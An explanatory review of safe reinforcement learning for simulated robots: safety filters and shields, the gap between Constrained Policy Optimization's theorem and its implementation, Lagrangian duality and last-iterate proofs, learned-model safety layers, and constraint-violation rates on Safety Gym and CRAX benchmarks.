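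With these remedies, the filter in the policy matched or outperformed the simpler design with a penalty, according to the researchers' statistical tests. However, training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long, and the gap was largest for the quadrotor and the building.

The agent in the building task receives 23 numbers, including forecasts of prices and weather, but the filter handles only three state variables.

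### The right size of penalty

Too large a penalty can be worse than none. With the filter in the environment, the largest penalty lowered TD3's return on the pendulum from −11.5 to −45.5. In the navigation task, every penalty that Markgraf and colleagues tried made A2C worse. The largest lowered its return from −19.5 to −56.1 and raised the number of interventions per episode from 57 to 100.

They attribute much of the difference between tasks to how well safety and performance align. The safe sets for the pendulum and quadrotor surround the target position, so staying well inside them also helps the agent reach its goal. In the navigation task, at least one obstacle always stands between the robot and its destination. The best action therefore often lies at the edge of the safe set, where a small change can trigger the filter.

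*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) found the same sensitivity in Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated robot tasks with obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often a PPO agent triggered its shield. At 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield above everything else, and its performance on the task collapsed.

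Frequent interventions matter even if nobody gets hurt, because sudden braking is hard on robots and unpleasant for the people around them. The shield used by Thumm and colleagues always keeps a plan for stopping safely. At each time step, it predicts one step of the intended movement followed by a complete emergency stop. It then checks whether the space the robot could occupy overlaps with the space an obstacle could reach in the same interval. If they overlap, the robot carries out the last emergency stop that passed the check. The proof assumes that the robot starts in a safe state and remains safe once it has stopped.

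To reduce the number of emergency stops, the researchers added an earlier check. Each decision by the agent lasts several time steps, and the check tests the whole movement in advance. If the movement might trigger a stop, "proactive replacement" tries random alternatives until one passes. "Proactive projection" instead looks for a point near the intended destination that the robot can reach without a collision. If either method fails to find a suitable action, the robot executes a neutral one. The original shield keeps running, so such a failure can cause an abrupt stop but not a safety violation.

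Thumm and colleagues compared these additions with constrained reinforcement learning on two Safety Gym tasks and on a task in which a robot arm works near a person. The constrained agent had to keep its emergency stops below a limit. This is a much safer use of a CMDP than limiting collisions directly, because an agent that exceeds its limit only brakes too often. The researchers report that their additions produced high-performing policies with few emergency stops and no safety violations. They describe their agent as the first in Safety Gym with a guarantee of zero violations. They also demonstrated the method on a real six-joint arm.

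### From a six-variable quadrotor to larger systems

Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results probably transfer to real systems even though their test problems were small. Engineers often verify a complicated machine using a simpler conformant model, whose disturbance term covers the differences between the two, and check that model against recorded data. But Krasowski and colleagues also call for comparisons on more complex benchmarks to find out whether their observations still hold. Few of the 47 studies with hard guarantees that they found in their literature search dealt with high-dimensional nonlinear systems.

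The argument for transfer is convincing for the absence of violations, which follows from the induction proof. This result holds for a machine with a hundred variables if a six-variable model covers everything that matters for safety. Agreement with recorded data is not enough to show that the model does this, because a machine may later do something that the recordings do not contain.

The argument is much weaker for the ranking of the methods, which rests only on measurements. A cruder model needs a larger disturbance term, which leaves fewer actions that the filter can prove safe. That could change how often each filter intervenes and how much room the agent has to learn. The benchmark did not test these effects, because the quadrotor's disturbances came from the same bounded set that the filter assumed. Even on the quadrotor, the ranking changed between learning algorithms, and in the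 experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, the better remedy for aliasing changed between balancing and navigation. Replacement with a failsafe controller is still a sensible default where the safe set is hard to describe, because it needs only one verified action. But these experiments do not establish that it will perform best on a larger system.

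## Which approximations void the proof when constrained reinforcement learning uses deep networks?

Constrained reinforcement learning needs only a cost signal and samples of behaviour, whereas the filter for the six-variable quadrotor needs a model of its dynamics. Researchers can therefore apply constrained reinforcement learning to simulated robots with a hundred state variables. The best-known algorithm with a claimed guarantee at this size is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented it as the first general-purpose method of its kind "with guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", even when the policy is a neural network. The guarantee concerns expected cost, so it would allow occasional unsafe steps even if it held exactly.

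### The bound behind CPO

CPO improves a policy in small steps. It has to choose each new policy $\pi$ using only data from the old one, $\pi_k$, so it estimates the new policy's cost as

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]$$

Here $J_C$ is the expected total cost, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, reduces the weight of each later step. The advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the expected extra cost if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ instead of an action chosen by the old policy. The formula combines the new policy's actions with the states that the old policy visited, so it is wrong to the extent that the new policy visits different states.

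To limit this error, CPO keeps the new policy close to the old one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the two policies' action distributions differ, averaged over the states the old policy visits. This average must not exceed a step size $\delta$. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region.

Achiam and colleagues derive the bound in three steps. A KL divergence of $\delta$ means that the two policies differ, on average, in at most a share $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of their choices. Small differences in choices add up over time, so the distributions of visited states can differ by up to $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\delta/2}$, summed over all states. Each unit of that difference can add at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to the cost, where

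$$\varepsilon = \max_s \big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}[A_C(s,a)]\big|$$

is the largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. If the estimated cost is within the limit $d$, the true cost of the new policy therefore satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the permitted overshoot is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the largest possible discounted cost is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, which an agent reaches by being unsafe at every step forever, so the bound rules out no policy even without any approximations.

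The slack enters in the second step of the derivation, which in this example allows the distributions of visited states to differ by 14, although two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2. A simpler argument shows that one update can never raise the cost by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, because the formula would be exact if the expectation above used the states visited by the new policy. With $\delta = 0.01$, this limit is tighter than CPO's whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.88. However, it allows a further rise of 10 at every update, while CPO's bound always starts from $d$.

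In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$. The permitted overshoot is then about $5{,}600\,\varepsilon$ and the largest possible cost is 200, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below roughly 0.035. In one task, where a robot collects apples and avoids eight bombs, the cost can't exceed 8, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0014. CPO never computes $\varepsilon$, which is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited. The trust region doesn't keep $\varepsilon$ small, because $\delta$ limits only an average.

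Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would keep every policy within the limit, provided the first one is. It penalizes moving away from the old policy heavily enough to cover the worst-case error. They don't use it because its steps could become very small when $\gamma$ is close to 1. In the example, reducing the overshoot from 140 to 1 would require a $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller if $\varepsilon$ stayed the same.

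### From the formula to the code

The proof of the cost bound assumes only that the new policy's estimated cost is at most $d$ and that its divergence from the old policy is at most $\delta$. An approximation that only makes the new policy worse than the best one available therefore does not void the bound, provided an exact check then confirms both conditions.

When choosing a step, CPO's code replaces the estimated cost with a linear approximation around the current network parameters, so the new policy's estimated cost may exceed $d$. The error grows roughly with the square of the step size, but bounding it would require a limit on how sharply the network's output can curve as its parameters change, which CPO does not compute. The code also replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic approximation, so the true divergence may exceed $\delta$. CPO does not bound this error either.

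The quadratic formula uses a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. The humanoid robot's policy has about 9,000 parameters, so its matrix has about 81 million entries. Inverting a matrix that large takes a lot of computation, so the code uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves the equations approximately by repeatedly improving a solution. A programmer can measure the remaining error by substituting the solution back into the equations. This error affects the direction of the step, but it breaks neither condition of the proof if a check follows.

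That check is a line search, which shortens the proposed step until the estimated cost and the divergence both meet their limits on the recorded data. Because it evaluates the actual network, it corrects the errors from all three shortcuts, but only as far as the data and the advantage estimates are accurate.

CPO makes its estimates from a finite sample. For the humanoid, each update used 50,000 steps, or 50 full-length episodes. An accident that happens in 1% of episodes has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the 50. Statistical theory can bound such sampling errors, but CPO adds no margin for them. It also uses the same data to choose a step and to check it, which favours steps that look safe by chance.

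The advantages come partly from a critic network that predicts future cost. Nobody has a bound on its error, and the line search can't detect it because it uses the same predictions. Achiam and colleagues saw the consequences in their more complex robots, where one setting of the advantage estimator made the code greatly overestimate the gradient of the cost and take unsafe steps. They chose a better setting after trying three values, so safe training depended on a tuning parameter that does not appear in the theorem.

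Sometimes these errors leave the agent with a policy so far over the limit that no step in the trust region can bring the approximated cost back under $d$. The code then takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as quickly as possible and ignores the reward. The estimated cost may still be above $d$ afterwards, so the bound does not apply. Achiam and colleagues give no limit on how many recovery steps the agent may need.

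"Constrained Policy Optimization" adds a safety margin to absorb approximation errors. The margin is a learned prediction of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and it is added to the real cost. Because the prediction is never negative, an agent that keeps the total under the limit also keeps the real cost under it, even if the prediction is poor. But nothing ensures that the margin is at least as large as the errors. In the experiments, it made up for almost all of them.

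CPO kept costs almost exactly at the limit for a simple robot with 9 state variables and close to it for robots with 32 and 102. These results are measurements, but later papers often apply the theorem to the implemented algorithm. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) credits CPO with theoretical guarantees of near-constraint satisfaction "throughout all training", in a passage that also describes the linearised version. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes the algorithm as bounding the worst-case violation at each update.

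### How CPO can stall under a zero cost limit

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that if a designer sets $d = 0$ to rule out all accidents, CPO may become safe without learning to do its task. Their example is essentially an agent that enters a room with probability $p$ and, once inside, takes an unsafe action with probability $q$. The only reward is in the room, so the reward is proportional to $p$ and the cost to $pq$. The best policy always enters and always acts safely, which earns the full reward at no cost.

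An agent that starts with $p = q = 0.5$ can't reach zero cost within one trust region, so it takes a recovery step, which reduces $pq$ as far as the trust region allows. Raising $p$ would increase the cost and use up some of the permitted divergence, so neither this step nor any later one raises $p$. The agent can therefore never earn more than half the available reward, even though it could safely earn all of it by reducing only $q$.

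The proof relies on no update reducing a probability to exactly zero, which holds for the KL divergence as Wagner and colleagues write it. Achiam and colleagues put the two policies in the opposite order, which allows a probability of zero, so the example does not carry over directly to their formula.

The measurements are better evidence about CPO as people run it. Wagner and colleagues compared each update with the direction that would increase the reward fastest. In a task with a simulated car, CPO's updates were mostly at an angle of 90 degrees or more to this direction, which suggests that it spent much of its training in recovery. CPO earned a reward of 0.96, compared with 7.5 for their own method, SB-TRPO, although both were about equally safe. But CPO did not stall on a hopping robot with a speed limit, where it scored 880 and SB-TRPO scored 860.

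SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the exact version reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward compatible with it. For the version with gradients, they prove that a sufficiently small step lowers the cost, and that it does not lower the reward if the directions that reduce cost and raise reward do not conflict. Both results for this version assume exact gradients, but their program estimates gradients from samples, so the proofs do not cover it. They recommend adding safeguards when deploying the resulting policies.

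### What duality proves about Lagrangian methods

The most common alternative to CPO is the adjustable weight on cost from the first section, here written $\lambda$ and called a Lagrange multiplier. For each weight, the best achievable score is

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi \big[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. This score is never lower than the best reward within the cost limit, because a policy that meets the limit loses nothing through the second term. The difference between the lowest value of $D(\lambda)$ and the best permitted reward is the duality gap.

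Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets the limit with room to spare, and the agent can choose any policy at all. The proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Total reward and total cost are both linear in these shares, and any weighted average of two policies' shares gives the shares of another policy. The problem is therefore a linear programme in these shares, for which the gap is zero.

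A limit of zero does not satisfy the second condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero. Wagner and colleagues point out that, in practice, the result also depends heavily on the initial value of $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ falls only while the cost is below the limit and so can never fall in this case. A small initial value can permit unsafe behaviour, while a large one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

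A neural network of fixed size does not satisfy the third condition, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can imitate any policy with an error of at most $\eta$ in every state. They show that the shares of time then differ by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 1, where the largest possible difference is 2. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost could differ by up to 50 out of a maximum of 100. This bound shrinks to zero as the network's imitation improves, so the theorem is a reason to expect that a large enough network can do well. But nobody knows $\eta$ for a particular network, and training may not find good parameters even if they exist.

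### The right weight can still give the wrong policy

Even a gap of zero doesn't ensure that the algorithm ends with an acceptable policy. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a risky route with reward 1 and cost 1 and a safe route with reward 0 and cost 0. If its average cost per trip must not exceed 0.3, the best policy takes the risky route on 30% of trips. But the risky route always scores higher when the weight on cost is below 1, and the safe route does when the weight is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy scores the same, including one that always takes the risky route.

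Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of this problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy. They solve it by giving the agent the current multipliers as an additional input and updating them while it acts. The robot would then keep switching between routes and meet its limit over time.

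A standard algorithm also switches between routes, but only during training. While the robot takes the risky route, the weight rises above 1. The robot then switches to the safe route, the weight falls, and the cycle repeats. Over all of training, it takes the risky route about 30% of the time, although each policy takes it always or never.

Most convergence proofs for these algorithms apply to a mixture policy, which is used by storing every policy from training and drawing one at random. The robot's mixture meets the limit on average but has a 30% chance of drawing a policy that always takes the risky route. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that practitioners instead deploy the final policy, which has no such guarantee and may oscillate.

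### Proofs for the final policy

Their method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. They prove that the final policy comes within $\epsilon$ of both the best reward and the cost limit after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$. The proof covers policies stored as tables, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state. It also covers log-linear policies, for which the designer describes each state-action pair with a fixed list of features and learning adjusts only the weight of each feature.

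The log-linear proof also requires the features to represent each intermediate policy with an error of order $\epsilon^{16}$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is $10^{-16}$ times some constant, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. In tests on simulated robots, a neural-network version of the method performed about as well as CPO and a standard Lagrangian method, but no proof covers those experiments.

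Later in the year, the same group's *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved these results by adding a reward for randomness, which removes the tie between the two routes. With a randomness weight of 0.1 and $\lambda$ of about 1.08, the robot has a single best policy, which takes the risky route on exactly 30% of trips. The new proof drops the condition on starting states and reduces the number of gradient evaluations to the order of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also relaxes the required accuracy of the features to the order of $\epsilon^4$, which in the example is $10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-16}$.

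The new proofs still cover only log-linear policies. Lu and colleagues list two results by other groups for more general policies, but these assume that the policy is Fisher non-degenerate, which roughly means that every change to the parameters noticeably affects behaviour. This assumption fails even for log-linear policies, and for any network with redundant parameters. All of these results allow a constraint violation of up to $\epsilon$, and they apply to the policy the agent has at the end of training, not the ones it tries during training.

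### Two filters with learned models

If a safety filter relies on a learned model, its proof depends on that model's error, even though the filter checks each action directly. Kushwaha and colleagues give torque limits on robot arms as an example of a constraint that must hold at every step. They cite the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues (2018), which projects each proposed action onto the set of actions that satisfy such constraints.

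The layer predicts a safety-relevant quantity $c$, such as speed or distance, one step ahead with a model that is linear in the action:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

A neural network learns $g$ from recorded steps. If at most one constraint is active at a time, a short formula then gives the nearest action whose predicted $c$ is within the limit.

Suppose the cart from the first section has a speed limit of 2 metres per second and is moving at 1.9. Each step lasts half a second, so the correct value of $g$ is 0.5, but the network has learned 0.4. The policy proposes an acceleration of 0.8. The layer reduces it to 0.25, which brings the predicted speed to exactly 2, but the cart reaches 2.025. The projection is exact, so the violation comes entirely from the error in the learned $g$. If the designer could prove that $g$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the layer could use 0.6 and allow only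 0.17, which would keep the cart under the limit. Training minimises the average error on recorded data, so it does not prove any such range.

Even with a perfect model, the layer could fail to enforce some constraints because it checks only one step ahead. If it had to keep the cart away from the wall, for example, it could let the cart go too fast to stop in time. A hard guarantee requires both a control invariant set and a bound on the model's error.

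Gaussian processes provide a margin of error, but the pendulum proof of Berkenkamp and colleagues holds only if the margins cover the true dynamics in every state at once. The theory gives a suitable width only if the designer knows how irregular the dynamics can be. In practice, users often estimate that irregularity from the data and set the width to two or three standard deviations. If errors were independent, the chance that 100 predictions all fell within two standard deviations would be less than 1%.

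Estimating irregularity from the data can also make the margins too narrow. For example, a car driven gently on a dry road produces smooth data, which lead to narrow margins even at speeds where the tyres would begin to slip. Larger problems also need approximations, because the work of exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. The original proof does not cover the margins these approximations produce.

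The table compares what each proof requires with what the software does.

| Method | What the theorem requires | What the code does | What remains proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, estimates | Exact costs and advantages of the old policy | Uses a finite sample and a learned critic | No limit on the true cost |
| CPO, choice of step | Estimated cost at most $d$, divergence at most $\delta$ | Linearises, approximates, then runs a line search | Both conditions hold on the recorded data, as estimated |
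| CPO, recovery | A step that meets both conditions | Reduces the cost when it finds no such step | No limit tied to $d$ |
| Lagrangian, duality | Bounded rewards, room below the limit, free choice of policy | Trains a network of fixed size | A small gap if the network is expressive enough, by an unknown margin |
| Lagrangian, mixture | A random draw from all policies in training | Deploys the final policy | Nothing about the final policy |
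| Lagrangian, final policy | A table, or log-linear policy with accurate features | Trains a deep network | Near-compliance for tables and log-linear policies only |
| Safety layer | A bound on model error and a control invariant set | Fits a linear model and looks one step ahead | The action satisfies the learned model |
| Gaussian process | Margins that cover the true dynamics everywhere | Estimates irregularity and picks a width | Safety with high probability if the margins happen to be wide enough |

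## How often do deep safe reinforcement learning algorithms break their constraints?

No proof bounds the true cost of a deep network trained with CPO or a Lagrangian method, so researchers can only measure how safe such an agent is by running it in simulation and counting violations. Published violation rates range from almost zero to nearly every episode. Much of this spread comes from differences in the task, the cost limit and the definition of a violation, so a rate means little without them.

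### Robots, sensors and costs

Most of the evidence comes from a family of benchmarks that began with Safety Gym in 2019 and that Safety-Gymnasium has maintained and extended since 2023. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, push a box, press the right button or move in circles while avoiding hazards. The Point and Car robots roll across the floor, and the Ant walks on four legs. They detect nearby objects with simulated lidar, which measures distances in several directions. In the velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. GUARD, another benchmark from 2023, offers a wide choice of robots, tasks and constraints.

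*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved this kind of test onto graphics processors, which made it 25 to 180 times faster than Safety-Gymnasium at peak speed. It also made the inherited navigation tasks harder and added new ones. A humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, a two-legged walker must place its feet between hazards, and a six-legged spider must walk without using some of its legs. Some costs are fixed for each unsafe step, and others grow with the severity of the violation.

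In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam and colleagues (2025) applied the same expected-cost approach to industrial planning and scheduling problems. They found that some were tractable, while others exposed basic limitations of current algorithms.

The usual cost limit in the robot benchmarks is 25 per episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, an agent can be unsafe for 2.5% of every episode and still meet its constraint.

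Even this lenient limit was hard to meet in early tests. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and found that CPO exceeded its limit in almost all of the environments, and that simpler Lagrangian methods were more reliable. Safety-Gymnasium later added SafePO, a library of safe learning algorithms, which made such comparisons much easier.

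### Three ways to count

Papers use the word "safe" for at least three different measurements:

- **Final average cost:** the trained agent's mean cost per episode, which researchers compare with the limit. This matches what a CMDP asks for.
- **Violations during training:** how often, or by how much, the agent exceeded the limit while it was still learning.
- **Violation-free episodes:** the share of episodes with no unsafe step at all.

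The first two can disagree with the third because they treat any cost up to 25 as acceptable. An agent with an acceptable average can also exceed 25 in many individual episodes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated swimmer with a speed limit. One of its agents ended with an average cost of 21.3, but 38% of that agent's episodes exceeded 25. An algorithm that keeps the average exactly at the limit, as Lagrangian methods are meant to, could easily exceed it in close to half of all episodes.

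### With the limit set to zero

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit makes no sense where any violation would be catastrophic. They set the limit to zero for every algorithm and counted violation-free episodes. Their agents received up to 88 numbers at each step and trained for 20 million steps, with five runs per algorithm. The table shows results for Point Goal at level 2, the hardest level, over the last 50 training episodes.

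| Algorithm | Violation-free episodes | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 110 | 7.2 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 88 | 6.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 42 | 2.8 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 17 | 0.1 |
| CPO | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |

Safer algorithms generally earned less reward. CPO had the best safety record in the table, but its negative reward suggests that the robot mostly moved away from its goal, which is an easy way to avoid the hazards between it and the goal. SB-TRPO was somewhat less safe than CPO but made progress on the task.

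SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would count as safe under the usual limit, even though about one episode in three contained a violation. Episodes without violations had zero cost, so those with violations must have averaged about 56. TRPO-Lagrangian had almost the same average cost, but fewer of its episodes contained violations, and those averaged about 81.

The algorithms did much better on simpler tasks. In the hopping task with a speed limit, SB-TRPO, CPO and FOCOPS all completed practically every episode without a violation. TRPO-Lagrangian did so in 60% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across the five runs. A spread that large means some runs were almost always safe and others almost never, so the 60% average does not describe any individual trained agent.

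On Point Goal and Car Goal, none of the eleven algorithms reached 90%. Wagner and colleagues suspect shared causes, particularly costs that occur too rarely to learn from and noisy gradient estimates from limited samples.

With the limit raised to 15, the other algorithms used the extra allowance on the easier tasks and became less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but became clearly less safe.

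### Eight tasks at three levels

Tomilin and colleagues ran a larger comparison with the usual cost limit of 25. They trained seven safe algorithms and ordinary PPO on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps per combination. They called a final policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25.

| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
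|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier faster | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
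| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The seven safe algorithms together met the limit in 42 of 56 cases at level 1, 35 at level 2 and 34 at level 3. These counts don't distinguish small violations from large ones. PPOPID's four failures at level 2 had average costs between 25.2 and 26.5, only slightly over the limit. PPOSauté's failures were much larger, with average costs of 244 in a pushing task and 481 for the humanoid with a speed limit.

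The passes vary just as much. At level 1, PPO, which has no safety mechanism, met the limit on the low-ceiling and walker tasks, so a pass there is not evidence that the safe algorithms work. At level 3, the spider must keep four of its six feet off the ground. Five algorithms met the limit there with a reward of 0.1 or less, meaning the spider had barely learned to walk. PPO earned 15.6 on the same task, with a constraint cost of 136.

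PPOLag stayed within the cost limit more often than any other algorithm in the table, but often by doing very little. On the hardest version of Point Goal, it earned a reward of 7 at an average cost of 18.8. P3O earned 56 at a cost of 23.5, which was also within the limit. For this reason, Tomilin and colleagues rate P3O and FOCOPS as the strongest algorithms overall, even though both exceeded the limit more often than PPOLag.

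### The humanoid

The humanoid is the largest robot in these experiments. It has 23 degrees of freedom, each with a position and a speed, so its state has about 46 dimensions. Its observations contain 376 numbers, including the forces in its joints. Both figures are far beyond the six variables at which grid methods stop being practical.

Ordinary PPO ran well over the speed limit and reached an average cost of 1,153 at level 1. These are the results for the safe algorithms on the same task:

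| Algorithm | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPOCost | 1.0 | 2,221 |
| FOCOPS | 3.1 | 228 |
| PPOLag | 12.0 | 2,443 |
| PPOPID | 14.3 | 2,416 |
| P3O | 19.3 | 1,626 |
| CRPO | 29.0 | 2,824 |
| PPOSauté | 480.5 | 2,867 |

Five of the seven algorithms met the limit, and four of those five learned to move forward reasonably well. Their rewards are lower than PPO's 5,376, but some loss is unavoidable when the task rewards speed and the constraint limits it. This is good evidence, though from only one task, that constrained learning can control the average cost of a complex simulated body.

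On level 3 of the low-ceiling task, by contrast, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O had costs of about 5 or 6, less than a quarter of the limit. PPOLag's reward was about half of PPO's. Tomilin and colleagues got better results on this task by training agents on the easier levels first, which suggests that direct training had made the agents more cautious than necessary.

### What happens before the final score

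A final average leaves out the agent's behavior earlier in training, so Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four of the algorithms exceeded the limit throughout training at level 1. P3O, PPOLag and PPOPID broke the humanoid's cost limit during training but met it at the end. P3O's excess averaged more than 25, so a typical policy during training was far less safe than the final one. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit, but it hardly learned the task.

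In the pushing and circling tasks, all four algorithms noticeably violated their constraints, because an agent without a model must first discover which actions are unsafe. This is harmless in simulation but would be a serious obstacle on a real robot, since 500 million humanoid steps of 0.015 seconds each amount to about 87 days of uninterrupted movement.

Zhang and colleagues counted training episodes whose cost exceeded 25. Violations were most frequent in CarButton, in which a car must press the correct button while avoiding other buttons, hazards and moving obstacles. PPO with a plain multiplier exceeded the limit in 89.8% of episodes. The PID version, which also reacts to the current size and trend of the violation, still exceeded it in 85.1%.

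Their own method, ADRC, brought it down to 50.2%. A plain multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late. ADRC continuously estimates disturbances from recent costs and corrects for them. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually tightens to 25. The average cost on CarButton fell from 84 to 34, still above the limit. For DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored experience, about 99% of episodes exceeded the limit whichever multiplier the researchers used.

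The Ant had far fewer violations. PPO with a plain multiplier exceeded the limit in less than 0.5% of training episodes in three of the four Ant tasks, and in 14% of episodes in the fourth. The low rates may be due to poor learning, since an Ant that has not yet learned to walk rarely reaches a hazard. The tables for these tasks list costs without rewards, so they don't show how well the Ant learned.

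In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to control the distribution of episode costs instead of the average. Their method compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour. If the two are close enough, the next update pursues reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost. The updates come from CPO.

During the last fifth of training on the easiest version of Point Goal with hazards, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes stayed within the cost limit of 25, compared with 25.8% for plain CPO. Counting only the episodes within the limit, the average return was 9.8 for SteinGate and 19.2 for CPO. EVO, an earlier method that models extreme costs explicitly, matched SteinGate's safety record but had an average return of only 3.7.

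This is the best evidence among these papers that an algorithm can keep nearly every episode within a positive limit. It covers only the end of training, and an episode that stays within the limit may still include unsafe steps. The test that Chemingui and colleagues call a certificate is a statistical estimate from sampled episodes. When recent costs look clearly safe, the program replaces the theoretical bound with a sample average.

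### The problem of home-made baselines

Researchers who propose a new algorithm usually run the competing ones themselves, and the results for the same algorithm can differ greatly between papers. Chemingui and colleagues set the limit to 25 on the easier version of Point Goal and found that CPO exceeded it in 74% of late training episodes. Wagner and colleagues used a harder version and a limit of zero, yet CPO violated the constraint in only 14% of episodes.

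Results also depend on hyperparameters. Tomilin and colleagues varied how far PPO may change its policy in one update. Reducing this setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O in the pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, with costs still close to the limit. They then overtook FOCOPS, which had done best on this task in the main comparison, where the setting was 0.3.

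PPOSauté was even more sensitive. With the parameter that determines how it discounts the remaining cost budget set to 0.95, the agent ignored the limit and reached costs between 84 and 102 on three tasks. At 0.999, it stayed within the limit on all three, but its reward fell below zero on two. Its poor record in the CRAX table may therefore be due as much to the chosen value as to the method. In tests by Chemingui and colleagues, a version of Sauté stayed within the limit in more than 99% of late episodes on two circling tasks, but in only about 57% on two goal tasks.

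Headline figures can also come from unusually favourable settings. Zhang and colleagues state that ADRC reduces violations by up to 74%, their size by 89% and average cost by 67%. All three figures correspond to one test with a racing car, in which the researchers tried three values of an ADRC control parameter. With the best value, 20% of episodes exceeded the limit, compared with 79% for PID. In the main comparison on the same task, which averaged five runs, the rates were 47% and 72%, a reduction of about 35%, or roughly half the headline figure.

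Too few runs are another source of error. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the mean with three runs and about ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs agreed closely, but later runs gave different results. Wagner and colleagues used five runs, as did Zhang and colleagues, and Chemingui and colleagues used six. Differences as large as those on CarButton or Point Goal probably hold despite this uncertainty, but many of the finer rankings may not.

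CRAX has an advantage here because it is meant to compare existing algorithms, not to promote a new one. However, according to the paper, absolute scores on its redesigned navigation tasks are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results.

### Safe behaviour from camera images

All the results above come from agents that receive lidar readings, joint positions and similar measurements. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel colour images. One camera was mounted on the robot, and another showed the robot from outside. Each image contains 12,288 numbers, compared with 62 in the Point robot's usual observation.

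On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned anything useful from images, even at the easiest level. Ordinary PPO failed too, so the main difficulty was learning the task itself. The results on these five tasks therefore can't be used to judge whether the safety mechanisms would work with camera input.

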